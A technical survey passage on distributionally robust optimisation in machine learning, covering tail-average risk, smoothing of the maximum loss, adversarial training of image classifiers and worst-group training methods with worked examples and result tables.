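The best t is a common measure of risk called the value-at-risk. But as Rockafellar and Uryasev point out, it is hard to minimise because it can have many local minima, and it can penalise diversification. For example, if two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 4%, and q = 5%, the value-at-risk of each loan is 0, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. The chance that at least one loan fails is 7.84%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100. The tail average is 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

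The original derivation assumed that losses have a continuous distribution. The losses on these loans are discrete, and the worst 5% for the pair includes only some of the cases where exactly one loan fails. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses, including those on any finite training set.

To minimise the tail average over θ, we can minimise over θ and t together, without first working out which losses are the worst. If the loss is convex in θ, the joint problem is convex too, and if the loss is linear in θ, the joint problem is a linear program. For normally distributed losses, the tail average equals the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, so minimising it among portfolios with the same expected return gives the same answer as minimising the variance. Rockafellar and Uryasev used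 this to check their method.

### A cap on every weight

The Lagrangian of the problem with paid slack shows what the price does to the weights. Attaching a multiplier ψᵢ to each constraint gives

t + Σsᵢ/(qn) + Σψᵢ(ℓᵢ − t − sᵢ).

As in the ordinary epigraph form, the minimum over t is finite only if the multipliers sum to one. The new part is the slack. The coefficient of sᵢ is 1/(qn) − ψᵢ, and if it were negative, we could push the Lagrangian to −∞ by raising sᵢ. So the dual is

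maximise Σψᵢℓᵢ over probability distributions ψ with ψᵢ ≤ 1/(qn).

Each example has probability 1/n in the training set, so the cap of 1/(qn) on its weight is 1/q times that probability. The tail average is therefore a distributionally robust objective whose candidates are all distributions that give no example more than 1/q times its training probability. With q = 1, the only candidate is the training distribution, and the objective is the average loss. With q at or below 1/n, the cap is at least 1 and restricts nothing, so the objective is the maximum loss. Slack on one example then adds at least as much to the objective as raising t by the same amount for all examples.

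On the four targets, a cap of 1/(4q) on the weight of the 10 produces the following solutions.

| q | Largest weight on one target | Best θ | Tail average | Loss at the 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.33 | 10/3 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

For q = 3/4, the three largest losses are at the 10 and two of the zeros, and their average (2θ² + (10 − θ)²)/3 is smallest at θ = 10/3. Once q is 1/2 or less, the cap allows a weight of 1/2 on the 10, as in the worst-case distribution, so lowering q further has no effect.

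With 999 zeros and one 10, minimizing the average loss over the worst fraction q of the data gives θ = 0.01/q, which rises as q shrinks until it reaches 5 at q = 0.002. For the worst 10%, θ is 0.1 and the loss at the 10 is still 98. If the 10 is a mistake, this keeps θ close to 0, though ten times as far away as the 0.01 that the ordinary average gives. But it barely reduces the loss for the 10 if that point is a real user.

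The cap does give larger groups a guarantee. If a group makes up a share p of the data, each of its examples is 1/p times as likely within the group as in the full data. When p is at least q, the group's own distribution is one of the candidates, so the group's average loss is at most the tail average. This holds for every group with a share of at least q, even if nobody knows which examples belong to it.

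### Smoothing the maximum

Researchers in optimisation have worked out how many evaluations of a single loss or its gradient it takes to bring the maximum of n convex losses within ε of its minimum. In the standard setting, moving θ by some distance changes each loss by at most that distance, and the starting point is within distance 1 of a minimiser.

The simplest approach, the subgradient method, computes all n losses and steps against the gradient of the largest. Near the optimum, the example with the largest loss keeps changing, and the method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps, or n/ε² loss evaluations.

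The standard way to go faster is to replace the maximum with a smooth function, the softmax:

S(θ) = μ ln Σ exp(ℓᵢ(θ)/μ), with μ = ε/(2 ln n).

The sum is at least its largest term and at most n times that term, so S is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most μ ln n = ε/2. Minimising S to within ε/2 therefore solves the original problem to within ε. The tilted loss of Li and colleagues differs only in using an average instead of the sum. This lowers it by the constant μ ln n, so it approaches the maximum from below.

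For the four targets and ε = 1, μ is 0.36 and S is smallest at θ = 4.98, where the largest loss is 25.2, well within 1 of the optimum. This θ is slightly below 5 because each of the three zeros contributes a term to the sum.

Like the tilted loss, S is the best value the adversary can reach under an entropy penalty, and its gradient is the average of the individual losses' gradients, weighted in proportion to exp(ℓᵢ/μ). Since the weights change gradually with θ, accelerated gradient methods work on S. They need of order 1/ε steps, up to logarithms, provided the gradients of the individual losses do not change too abruptly. Yurii Nesterov developed this technique. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of his work, earlier methods for matrix games (two-player games with a table of payoffs) typically needed 1/ε² steps. A smaller μ makes S more accurate as an approximation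 but harder to minimise, so Nesterov's method sets μ in advance according to the number of steps it will take.

Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of the Near Optimality of LogSumExp Smoothing*, proved that no equally smooth function can do much better than the softmax. With μ = 1, the softmax exceeds the maximum by up to ln n. Any equally smooth function that is never below the maximum must exceed it somewhere by at least about 0.81 ln n when n is large. They also found functions that are slightly better than the softmax for every n.

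### The cost of minimising a maximum

Even with smoothing, each gradient of S requires all n losses. Carmon and colleagues avoided most of this work in their 2021 paper by keeping θ inside a small ball for many steps at a time. If the ball has a radius of about μ, no loss changes by more than about μ inside it, so the softmax weights change only by a constant factor. The method can therefore compute all n losses once, at the centre, and then take many steps that each use only a few examples drawn according to those weights. An acceleration scheme reaches a solution using about ε^(−2/3) such balls. The method needs nε^(−2/3) + ε^(−8/3) evaluations of individual losses and gradients in total, leaving out logarithms, as in all the counts below.

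They also proved that the first term is the best possible. Their hard instance contains a hidden chain of about ε^(−2/3) links, and a method has to discover every link to get close to the minimum. Each new link appears in only one of the n losses, so finding it takes on the order of n queries. *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods* (Asi, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) then reduced the second term to ε⁻², which matches the lower bound.

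The ball can be larger if the gradients also change slowly. *A Whole New Ball Game* (Carmon, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2023) approximates each loss near the centre by its tangent. The error of a tangent grows with the square of the distance, so the ball can have a radius of about √μ, and about ε^(−1/3) balls are enough. For large n this is again optimal up to logarithms. The last column of the table gives the value of each formula for a million examples and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

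| Method | Condition on the gradients | Evaluations | n = 10⁶, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgradient method | none | nε⁻² | 10 billion |
| Accelerated method on the softmax | weak smoothness | nε⁻¹ | 100 million |
| Asi and colleagues | none | nε^(−2/3) + ε⁻² | 22 million |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2023 | smoothness | nε^(−1/3) + ε⁻² | 4.7 million |
| Average loss, by SGD | none | ε⁻² | 10,000 |

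Minimizing the average loss still takes far less computation on large data sets, because the amount does not depend on n. Asi and colleagues showed that minimizing the maximum takes no more computation than minimizing the average when n is below about ε^(−4/3), which is 464 in this example. They caution that their algorithm and its 2021 predecessor are not yet practical. All of these guarantees require convex losses, so they do not cover neural networks. According to *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithm for Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2024), a quantum computer could reduce the dependence on n to √n.

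For linear losses, as in the support vector machine, computation is naturally measured by the number of products of the data matrix with a vector, since each product gives all n losses at once. *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity* (2026) reduces this number to about ε^(−2/3) for hard-margin support vector machines and matrix games. For the support vector machines, this nearly matches a known lower bound.

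*Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (Manoj and Patel, 2026) fits a linear model by minimizing the largest average squared error among m groups. The traditional approach applies an interior-point method, a standard algorithm for constrained convex problems, to the epigraph form. This is known to take at most about √m steps, each of which solves a system of linear equations. Copying every group several times increases this bound, although it does not change the problem. The paper's new method takes about r^(1/3)ε^(−2/3) steps, where ε is the relative error and r is the smaller of m and the rank of the data matrix (at most the number of features). Copying groups hardly affects this number. The interior-point method is still faster for very small ε.

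Manoj and Patel also solve problems between the average and the worst group, which sum each group's root-mean-square error raised to a power p. With p = 2 this is the average squared error, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. The number of steps grows as r to the power (p − 2)/(3p − 2), which is 0 for the average and rises to 1/3 for the maximum. At p = log₂ m, or about 10 for 1,000 groups, the objective is already within a factor of two of the largest error, so there is little reason to choose a very large p.

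## Worst perturbation and worst subgroup in neural networks (from 2013)

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give the wrong answer. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and researchers began to train neural networks on worst-case objectives because of this weakness.

The number of pixels explains part of the effect. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers. Suppose each can change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss has a slope of size 0.05 in every coordinate, positive in some and negative in others. Changes with random signs typically alter the loss by about 0.03 × 0.05 × √3072 = 0.08. An attacker who matches every sign to the slope raises the loss by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3072 = 4.6.

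### Training on the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to minimise the adversarial risk R, the average over the data of the largest loss near each example. Their set of allowed shifts δ is a box, in which no pixel value changes by more than ε. The attacker can search it separately for each example. An earlier attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. That is the exact maximum if the loss is linear in the input. Mądry and colleagues took several smaller steps instead:

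1. Start at a random point in the box around x.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has left the box, put it back at the edge.
4. After a set number of repetitions of steps 2 and 3, take an ordinary training step on the resulting input with the correct label y.

This search is projected gradient ascent. The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8 on a 0 to 255 scale, with seven steps of size 2, so each training step needed about eight gradients instead of one.

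Step 4 needs a justification, because the worst shift depends on θ. Danskin's theorem provides one when the worst shift is unique, since the gradient of the maximum is then the gradient of the loss at that shift, with the shift held fixed. Mądry and colleagues read the theorem as covering any worst shift, but when several shifts tie, a step against the gradient at one of them may not reduce the maximum. For the targets 0, 0, 0 and 10, suppose an adversary may replace each target with any other. At θ = 5 the replacements 0 and 10 are equally bad. The loss at 10 has gradient −10, so a descent step would increase θ, but θ = 5 already minimises R. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss and an exact search, and Mądry and colleagues had neither. They relied on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

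The search is inexact because the loss is not concave in δ, so gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The searches ended far apart but at almost the same loss. The paper conjectures that attackers who use only gradients will not find much worse shifts, but accepts that a few isolated, much higher maxima could exist. A failed attack does not rule out a worse shift, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The paper's network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, got 93.2% right against one run of 40 steps and 89.3% against twenty runs of 100 steps. An ordinary network for the same digits dropped from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack.

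CIFAR-10 was harder, and the adversarially trained network got only 45.8% of test images right against 20 steps of gradient ascent. On unaltered images it got 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Part of this loss of clean accuracy arises because a boundary that keeps whole boxes on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that only separates their centres, so the network needs more capacity. Small networks that could learn the ordinary task predicted a single class for every input when trained against the strong attack. The quality of the search also mattered, since networks trained on the one-step attack at this ε learned to handle its particular perturbations and had no robustness to gradient ascent.

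RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tests CIFAR-10 networks at the same ε with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In a copy of its table that Carlini used in a test question for chatbots, a 2023 network trained partly on 50 million synthetic images ranks first, with 71.07% accuracy under attack and 93.27% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks first a larger network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached about 74% under attack in 2024. Nine years after Mądry and colleagues' work, the best network on that list still misclassifies more than a quarter of test images under attack.

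It is harder to say how much robustness now lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026), which covers 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, warns that general accuracy statistics mix architectures, so they do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The extra images also complicate the comparison, since they would probably help an ordinary network too.

### Charging for distance

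A box forbids large changes and makes small ones free. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, charge for distance instead. The adversary may move an example z₀ anywhere, but pays γ times a cost, for example the squared distance:

φ(θ; z₀) = sup over z of [ℓ(θ; z) − γ‖z − z₀‖²].

Training minimises the average of φ over the data. An infinite price on changing the label y restricts the adversary to the input.

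The charge is the multiplier of a budget. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other by moving probability mass. Suppose the adversary may choose any distribution within distance ρ of the data distribution. For any such choice, the expected loss is the average of loss minus charge, plus the average charge, so it is at most E[φ] + γρ. Sinha and colleagues prove that the best γ makes this bound exact:

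largest expected loss = min over γ ≥ 0 of {γρ + E[φ(θ; z₀)]}.

Suppose again that x is uniform on [0, 1] and the loss is (x + δ − 1/2)². With a penalty of γδ² and γ above 1, the adversary's best shift is δ = (x − 1/2)/(γ − 1). If the average squared shift may be 0.01, then γ ≈ 3.89, and the average loss rises from 0.083 to 0.151. An adversary who can shift every input by up to 0.1 has the same average squared shift but raises the average loss only to 0.143. The penalized adversary does better because it moves inputs near the ends by up to 0.17 and those near the middle very little. E[φ] is also an average, so a small value does not guarantee that each input withstands a shift of 0.1.

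The penalty on squared distance makes the adversary's search easy when γ is large enough. If the slope of the loss in z changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for γ above L/2 the penalty curves more strongly than the loss. The loss minus the penalty is then strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. In the example L is 2, and the adversary's gain is unlimited when γ is 1 or less. Sinha and colleagues proved that, when the slope condition holds and γ is above L/2, stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the robust objective is zero, at the usual 1/√T rate for non-convex problems. Errors in the adversary's search add an amount to the bound that does not shrink with longer training.

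These guarantees do not apply to networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input. The slope of such a network jumps, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding its worst perturbation is NP-hard, so they recommend smooth units. A large γ also means a small budget, so they promise only small to moderate robustness. They report that their method matched or beat heuristic adversarial training when the perturbations were imperceptible. Training took five to ten times as long as training on the average loss, about the same as other adversarial training.

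### Why reweighting single examples can change nothing

An adversary can also leave the inputs unchanged and change how often each one occurs, as in the tail average. More generally, the adversary gives each data point z a weight r(z), the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subject to E[r] = 1 and E[f(r)] ≤ δ. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, and E[f(r)] is called an f-divergence. Choosing f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence, which bounds the norm of the weights. The distributions that satisfy these constraints form a divergence ball around the data distribution.

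Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that in classification this adversary can leave the result of training unchanged. Their first theorem concerns the loss that is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. All mistakes then have the same loss, so the adversary can give them all the same weight r₁ and all correct examples the same weight r₀. Averaging the weights within each set keeps the expected loss the same and, because f is convex, does not raise the divergence. What remains depends on the classifier only through its error rate e. For the Pearson divergence we can solve it exactly:

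worst expected loss = e + √(δe(1 − e)), as long as e is at most 1/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 20.4%, and 10% becomes 31.2%. The formula's value rises with e until that value reaches 1, so it ranks classifiers as the ordinary error rate does. A classifier whose mistakes all fall on one minority gets the same score as one with the same error rate whose mistakes are spread evenly.

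Training uses smoother losses, such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss. A second theorem covers these, assuming a known data distribution and a model that can represent any function. Suppose that at some image x the correct answer is "cat" with probability 60% and "dog" with probability 40%, but the robust classifier answers "dog". The classifier minimises the expected loss under the worst-case distribution, so that distribution must make "dog" more likely than "cat". This requires a larger weight on (x, dog) than on (x, cat). But the adversary could then shift a little probability from "dog" to "cat". The shift evens out the weights, so the divergence does not rise, and it increases the expected loss, because the classifier has the higher loss on "cat". This contradicts the assumption that the distribution was the worst case. The robust classifier therefore predicts the most likely class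 under the original distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has any mass.

For limited models and finite data, Hu and colleagues showed that, with a single real-valued output, every stationary point of the reweighted objective is also a stationary point of an ordinary average with a steeper loss. For example, with a fixed penalty weight γ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, minimising the adversary's value is the same as minimising the average of exp(ℓ/γ). If ℓ is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, and γ = 1, this is the average of 1 + e^(−m), which has the same minimiser as AdaBoost's exponential loss. A steeper loss can give a limited model a different θ, but mostly by making it more sensitive to outliers. This objection does not apply to regression, because there the robust loss used in training can also be the loss that matters in use.

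### Why fixed groups help

The proofs all depend on an adversary who can treat two neighbouring examples differently. Hu and colleagues therefore fix a set of groups and require the adversary to give every member of a group the same weight. To raise the weight of a mistake, the adversary must also raise the weight of all the correct answers in the same group. For the Pearson divergence and moderate δ, the worst expected loss becomes the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the groups' average losses.

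Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the data, and two classifiers each have an error rate of 10%. The first misclassifies the whole minority and nothing else, so the standard deviation of its group error rates is 0.3 and its score for δ = 0.5 is 31.2%. The second misclassifies 10% of each group, so its score is 10%. Reweighting individual examples instead of groups gives both classifiers a score of 31.2%.

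Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight data sets. The results below are for one of them, a set of letters of the alphabet, where the two classes served as the groups.

| Objective | Ordinary error | Error after the worst group shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| Weights on single examples | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Weights on groups | 19.3% | 22.5% |

Across the data sets, weighting single examples rarely improved on average-loss training in either ordinary error or error after a shift. Weighting groups usually lowered the error after a shift but raised the ordinary error. These classifiers are robust only to shifts between groups chosen in advance.

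### Training on the worst group

If the adversary may choose any mixture of the groups, the objective is the worst-group loss G. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss in group g. The threshold form is

minimise t over θ and t, subject to L_g(θ) ≤ t for every group g.

There is one constraint per group instead of one per data point, so the multipliers q_g form a distribution over groups. This is called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO.

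If losses are convex, some fixed set of weights q gives the same solution as the worst-group objective. Sagawa and colleagues show that this fails for non-convex losses. They construct two data points and a θ with a worst loss of 0.6, while every weighted average of the two losses has its minimum at some other θ, with a worst loss of 1. The weights therefore have to change during training. Their algorithm updates them as follows:

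1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(ηℓ), where ℓ is the example's loss and η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
3. Take a training step on the example, multiplied by q_g.

The algorithm resembles boosting, with weights on groups instead of examples. If two groups keep average losses of 0.5 and 0.1 and η is 0.1, a hundred updates of each put 98% of the weight on the worse group. Picking the worst group separately in each batch would minimise a larger quantity than the worst group's average loss, and the algorithm avoids this by carrying its weights over from batch to batch. For convex losses its error after T updates falls as 1/√T, and an epoch takes less than 5% longer than with ordinary training. Gradient descent on a penalised threshold form is harder because it requires knowing whether a group's average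 loss exceeds the threshold t, and an estimate from a few examples is biased.

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned large networks on three tasks. Two used their waterbird and celebrity pictures, and the third used MultiNLI, a set of 206,175 sentence pairs. In each pair, the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 pairs whose second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first. The table gives the accuracy on the worst test group.

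| Training | Objective | Waterbirds | Celebrities | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Average loss | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Average loss | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Worst group | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Average loss | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
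| Early stopping | Worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With standard settings the worst-group objective did nothing for the celebrities and almost nothing for MultiNLI. Both objectives fitted nearly every training example in every group, and at zero loss they have the same minimisers. The errors came from poor generalisation on the small groups. (Waterbirds did improve by 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues describe the two objectives as performing similarly.)

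Regularisation changed this by making a perfect fit impossible, so the objective determined where the network lost accuracy. On the waterbirds task, with a penalty 10,000 times the default, average-loss training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training pictures correctly, compared with 97.5% for worst-group training. With early stopping, average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower for the worst-group objective. The strong penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

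Small groups still generalised worse, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the largest group, which has 3,498 pictures. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

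### Balancing the data instead

A much simpler remedy is to train the network on equal numbers of examples from every group. In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, this came close to group DRO in worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks (88.0% against 91.4%, and 83.3% against 88.9%) but fell well short on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%).

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 50 random settings per method and five runs of each, and added CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. Its simplest method discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds.

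| Worst-group accuracy | Celebrities | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Worst-group objective | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The worst-group objective was clearly better than balancing only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this is related to how few examples the negation words, which occur in 7% of the training pairs, help classify. Discarding examples also made training about seven times faster.

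Tuning mattered as much as the objective. Average-loss training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, against 63.7% in the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average-loss training, 14.9 for the worst-group objective and 10.4 for discarding data, so group labels helped more with model selection than with training.

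*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce worst-group error for classifiers with the largest possible margin when the data have heavy tails. As a one-dimensional example, suppose one class has 10,000 examples and the other 100, and the chance that an example lies more than d from its class centre towards the other class is e^(−d). The farthest such examples are then about ln 10,000 = 9.2 and ln 100 = 4.6 from their centres. The boundary with the largest margin lies midway between these two examples, which puts it 2.3 closer to the small class than the midpoint of the centres. This multiplies the small class's error rate by e^2.3, or about ten. Discarding all but 100 examples of the large class moves the boundary roughly back to the midpoint.

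Upweighting the small class instead would not move this boundary, because a classifier with the largest margin depends only on which examples exist. The documentation for the software library *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) lists the same contrast among earlier findings: in large networks, subsampling the majority can lower the minority's error where upweighting the minority fails.

Recent tests have not settled the dispute. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies a method that keeps a trained network's features and retrains only its final layer on balanced data. Balancing the groups consistently raised worst-group accuracy, but the results depended heavily on the balancing method, and repeating or upweighting minority examples could make accuracy collapse. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026),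 the worst-group objective generally beat last-layer retraining but took longer, and two methods that correct the network using explanations of its decisions beat both. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures with mixed results. Last-layer retraining leads on Waterbirds, 92.1% to 90.7%, and the worst-group objective leads on the celebrity data, 89.3% to 86.9%, though differences this small can come from tuning alone.

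A lower loss also does not guarantee better answers. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), a model assigns codes and sub-codes to text. The standard worst-group method lowered the average group loss compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, fell by 2.11 points for codes and 1.35 for sub-codes. Modifying the weight update raised both scores by 1.13 points.

Unbalanced mixtures of groups can also work well. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the mean group accuracy for 117,649 mixtures of four groups in a theoretical model with normally distributed features. The balanced mixture reached 0.921, and a tenth of all mixtures reached at least 0.918. Their experiments with images and text also found unbalanced mixtures that did about as well as the balanced one. Evening out the groups may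 therefore not be the best use of a budget for collecting more data.

### Comparing each group with its own best

The worst-group objective doesn't distinguish groups the model neglects from groups that are simply hard to predict. Suppose the targets of group A average 0 with a variance of 9, the targets of group B average 4 with a variance of 1, and the model is a single number θ. Under squared loss, the average losses of the two groups are θ² + 9 and (θ − 4)² + 1. The worst-group solution is θ = 1, where both equal 10. But A's loss is at least 9 for any θ, while B's could be as low as 1. If A's variance were 17, the worst-group solution would be θ = 0, the same as fitting the model to A alone.

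The remedy is to apply Savage's regret to groups. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) minimise the largest excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that the model class can achieve on that group alone. In the example, the excess losses are θ² and (θ − 4)², and the larger of the two is smallest at θ = 2, where they are equal. The raw losses there are 13 for the noisy group and 5 for B, which are 3 higher and 5 lower than under the worst-group objective. Using excess losses does not change the minimiser of the average loss, since it only subtracts a constant.

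Konti and colleagues work with hospital patients who have had different tests. A group is a set of patients with the same combination of tests, and a group with fewer tests may have a higher attainable loss for that reason alone. Nobody knows the best attainable loss, so they estimate it:

1. Split each group's patients into parts and set one part aside.
2. Choose a model architecture by cross-validation on the remaining parts, train it on them, and record its loss on the part set aside.
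3. Repeat with each part in turn and average the recorded losses.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, without going below zero.

Step 2 uses different patients to choose the architecture and to evaluate it, because using the same patients for both would make the estimate too low. The margin guards against estimates that are too high, which hide some of a group's excess loss and lead the adversary to give that group too little weight. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, the solution does not change.

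They report worst-group losses up to 79% lower and excess losses up to 95% lower than earlier methods on medical data. These are the largest gains among several comparisons, and they come from groups that differ in attainable loss or have too little data of their own. Their model also has a separate encoder for each group and a shared internal representation, so the gains are not due to the objective alone. Chernoff's objection to regret also applies to excess loss, because adding a new model to the class can reverse the choice between two old ones.

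### Protecting inputs inside a group

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, also protect the individual members of each group. They build on a method by Jo and colleagues that combines two adversaries. One picks the worst mixture of groups, and the other moves every example of group g by up to a radius ε_g. To keep the problem manageable, the shifts apply to the network's internal representation of the input instead of its pixels, which gives

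minimise over θ the maximum over g of the average over group g of the largest loss within distance ε_g.

Jo and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with one gradient step and set each group's radius ε_g in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the group's size. On Waterbirds, this gives the smallest group a radius eight times that of the largest. Shen and colleagues consider both choices too crude. For two classes and the logistic or hinge loss, they show that the problem is equivalent to a convex one with no inner maximum. This holds because the final layer is linear in the representation, so the worst shift of a given length has a known effect on the margin. With more classes, they get only an upper bound.

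They also learn the radii from data. An inner problem trains the final layer for given radii, and an outer problem adjusts the radii and the rest of the network to reduce the worst-group loss on held-out data, which must have group labels. They report significant gains in worst-group performance when both the mixture of groups and the contents of the minority group change between training and testing.

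*DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to outline organs and tumours in medical images while an adversary reweights the patients in each subgroup within a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius ρ. For small ρ, the subgroup's worst-case loss is approximately its mean loss plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. At ρ = 0.02, the added term is 0.2 standard deviations.

Hu and colleagues' negative result does not rule this out. Their first theorem needs a loss with only two values, but the quality of a patient's outline can range from useless to perfect. The weight also applies to a patient's whole image, so each patient acts as a small fixed group of pixels. On retinal images with three racial groups, the method raised the mean overlap score of the worst tenth of patients by up to 8.4 points over a network that uses the subgroup only to select which of its parts process the image.

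### Groups without labels

All of these group methods require group labels, which are expensive to collect. Several methods estimate the groups instead. GEORGE clusters a trained network's internal representations within each class and applies the worst-group objective to the clusters. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with those examples repeated many times. The method assumes that a network first learns easy but unreliable cues, such as the background of a bird picture.

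Garg and colleagues work out when such errors identify a minority. Suppose 95% of 10,000 pictures have the typical background for their bird, and the first network predicts the bird that the background suggests in 98% of cases. It is then wrong on 490 of the 500 atypical pictures and 190 of the 9,500 typical ones, so 72% of its errors are atypical pictures. If it follows the background in only 95% of cases, the share is half. Wrong labels also lower the share. If 2% of labels are wrong and the network still follows the background in 98% of cases, the share falls from 72% to 56%, and the second round of training repeats the mislabelled pictures along with the atypical ones.

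One proposed method splits the training data by whether the network classifies each example correctly, trains separate final layers for the easy and hard parts, and keeps this tree of layers in the finished classifier. Without using any group labels, it sent 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men to the hard branches.

The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues gives little reason to prefer elaborate methods that guess the groups. Just Train Twice reached a mean worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, only 0.6 points above training on the average loss. Sampling the classes equally often, which needs no group labels in training, reached 76.2%. These figures depended on group labels in the validation data.

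If labels exist for a few examples, researchers can train a separate network to estimate each remaining example's probability of belonging to each group. The example then counts towards every group's average loss, weighted by those probabilities. Shen and colleagues train this second network to lower the main model's worst-group loss on held-out data, so it does not have to identify the groups accurately. Group labels can also be unavailable in medical research because patient records are missing. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) includes a version of the worst-group objective that uses discovered groups in place of recorded ones. Its guarantee covers only the discovered groups, so a real subgroup scattered thinly across them can still have a high loss.

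## Sampling from the worst-case distribution (from 2021)

The training methods described so far look for the worst shift of an image or the worst group. We can instead draw points from the density ψ in the Lagrangian, which favours points with a high loss, and take ordinary training steps on them. Robey and colleagues built an algorithm for image classifiers on this idea in 2021, and Moro and Chamon used it in 2024 to solve differential equations.

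### Shifts drawn in proportion to the loss

For the adversarial risk, the density over an example's shifts is proportional to how far the loss exceeds that example's threshold t. Nobody knows the right t in advance, and near the optimum the density may be positive only on a tiny set of shifts. Robey and colleagues therefore set t = 0, which makes the density proportional to the loss.

To draw from this distribution, they adapt Langevin sampling, a method from physics. At each step, the sampler moves a point uphill on the logarithm of the density and adds random noise. Over many steps, the points it visits follow the density. The sampler doesn't need the constant that makes the density integrate to one, because the logarithm turns it into an added constant, which has no gradient. For images, the resulting algorithm is almost the same as projected gradient ascent, the search used in standard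 adversarial training, except that it adds a small random number to each pixel's slope before taking the sign. Without this noise the two would be identical, because taking the logarithm of the loss does not change the sign of any slope.

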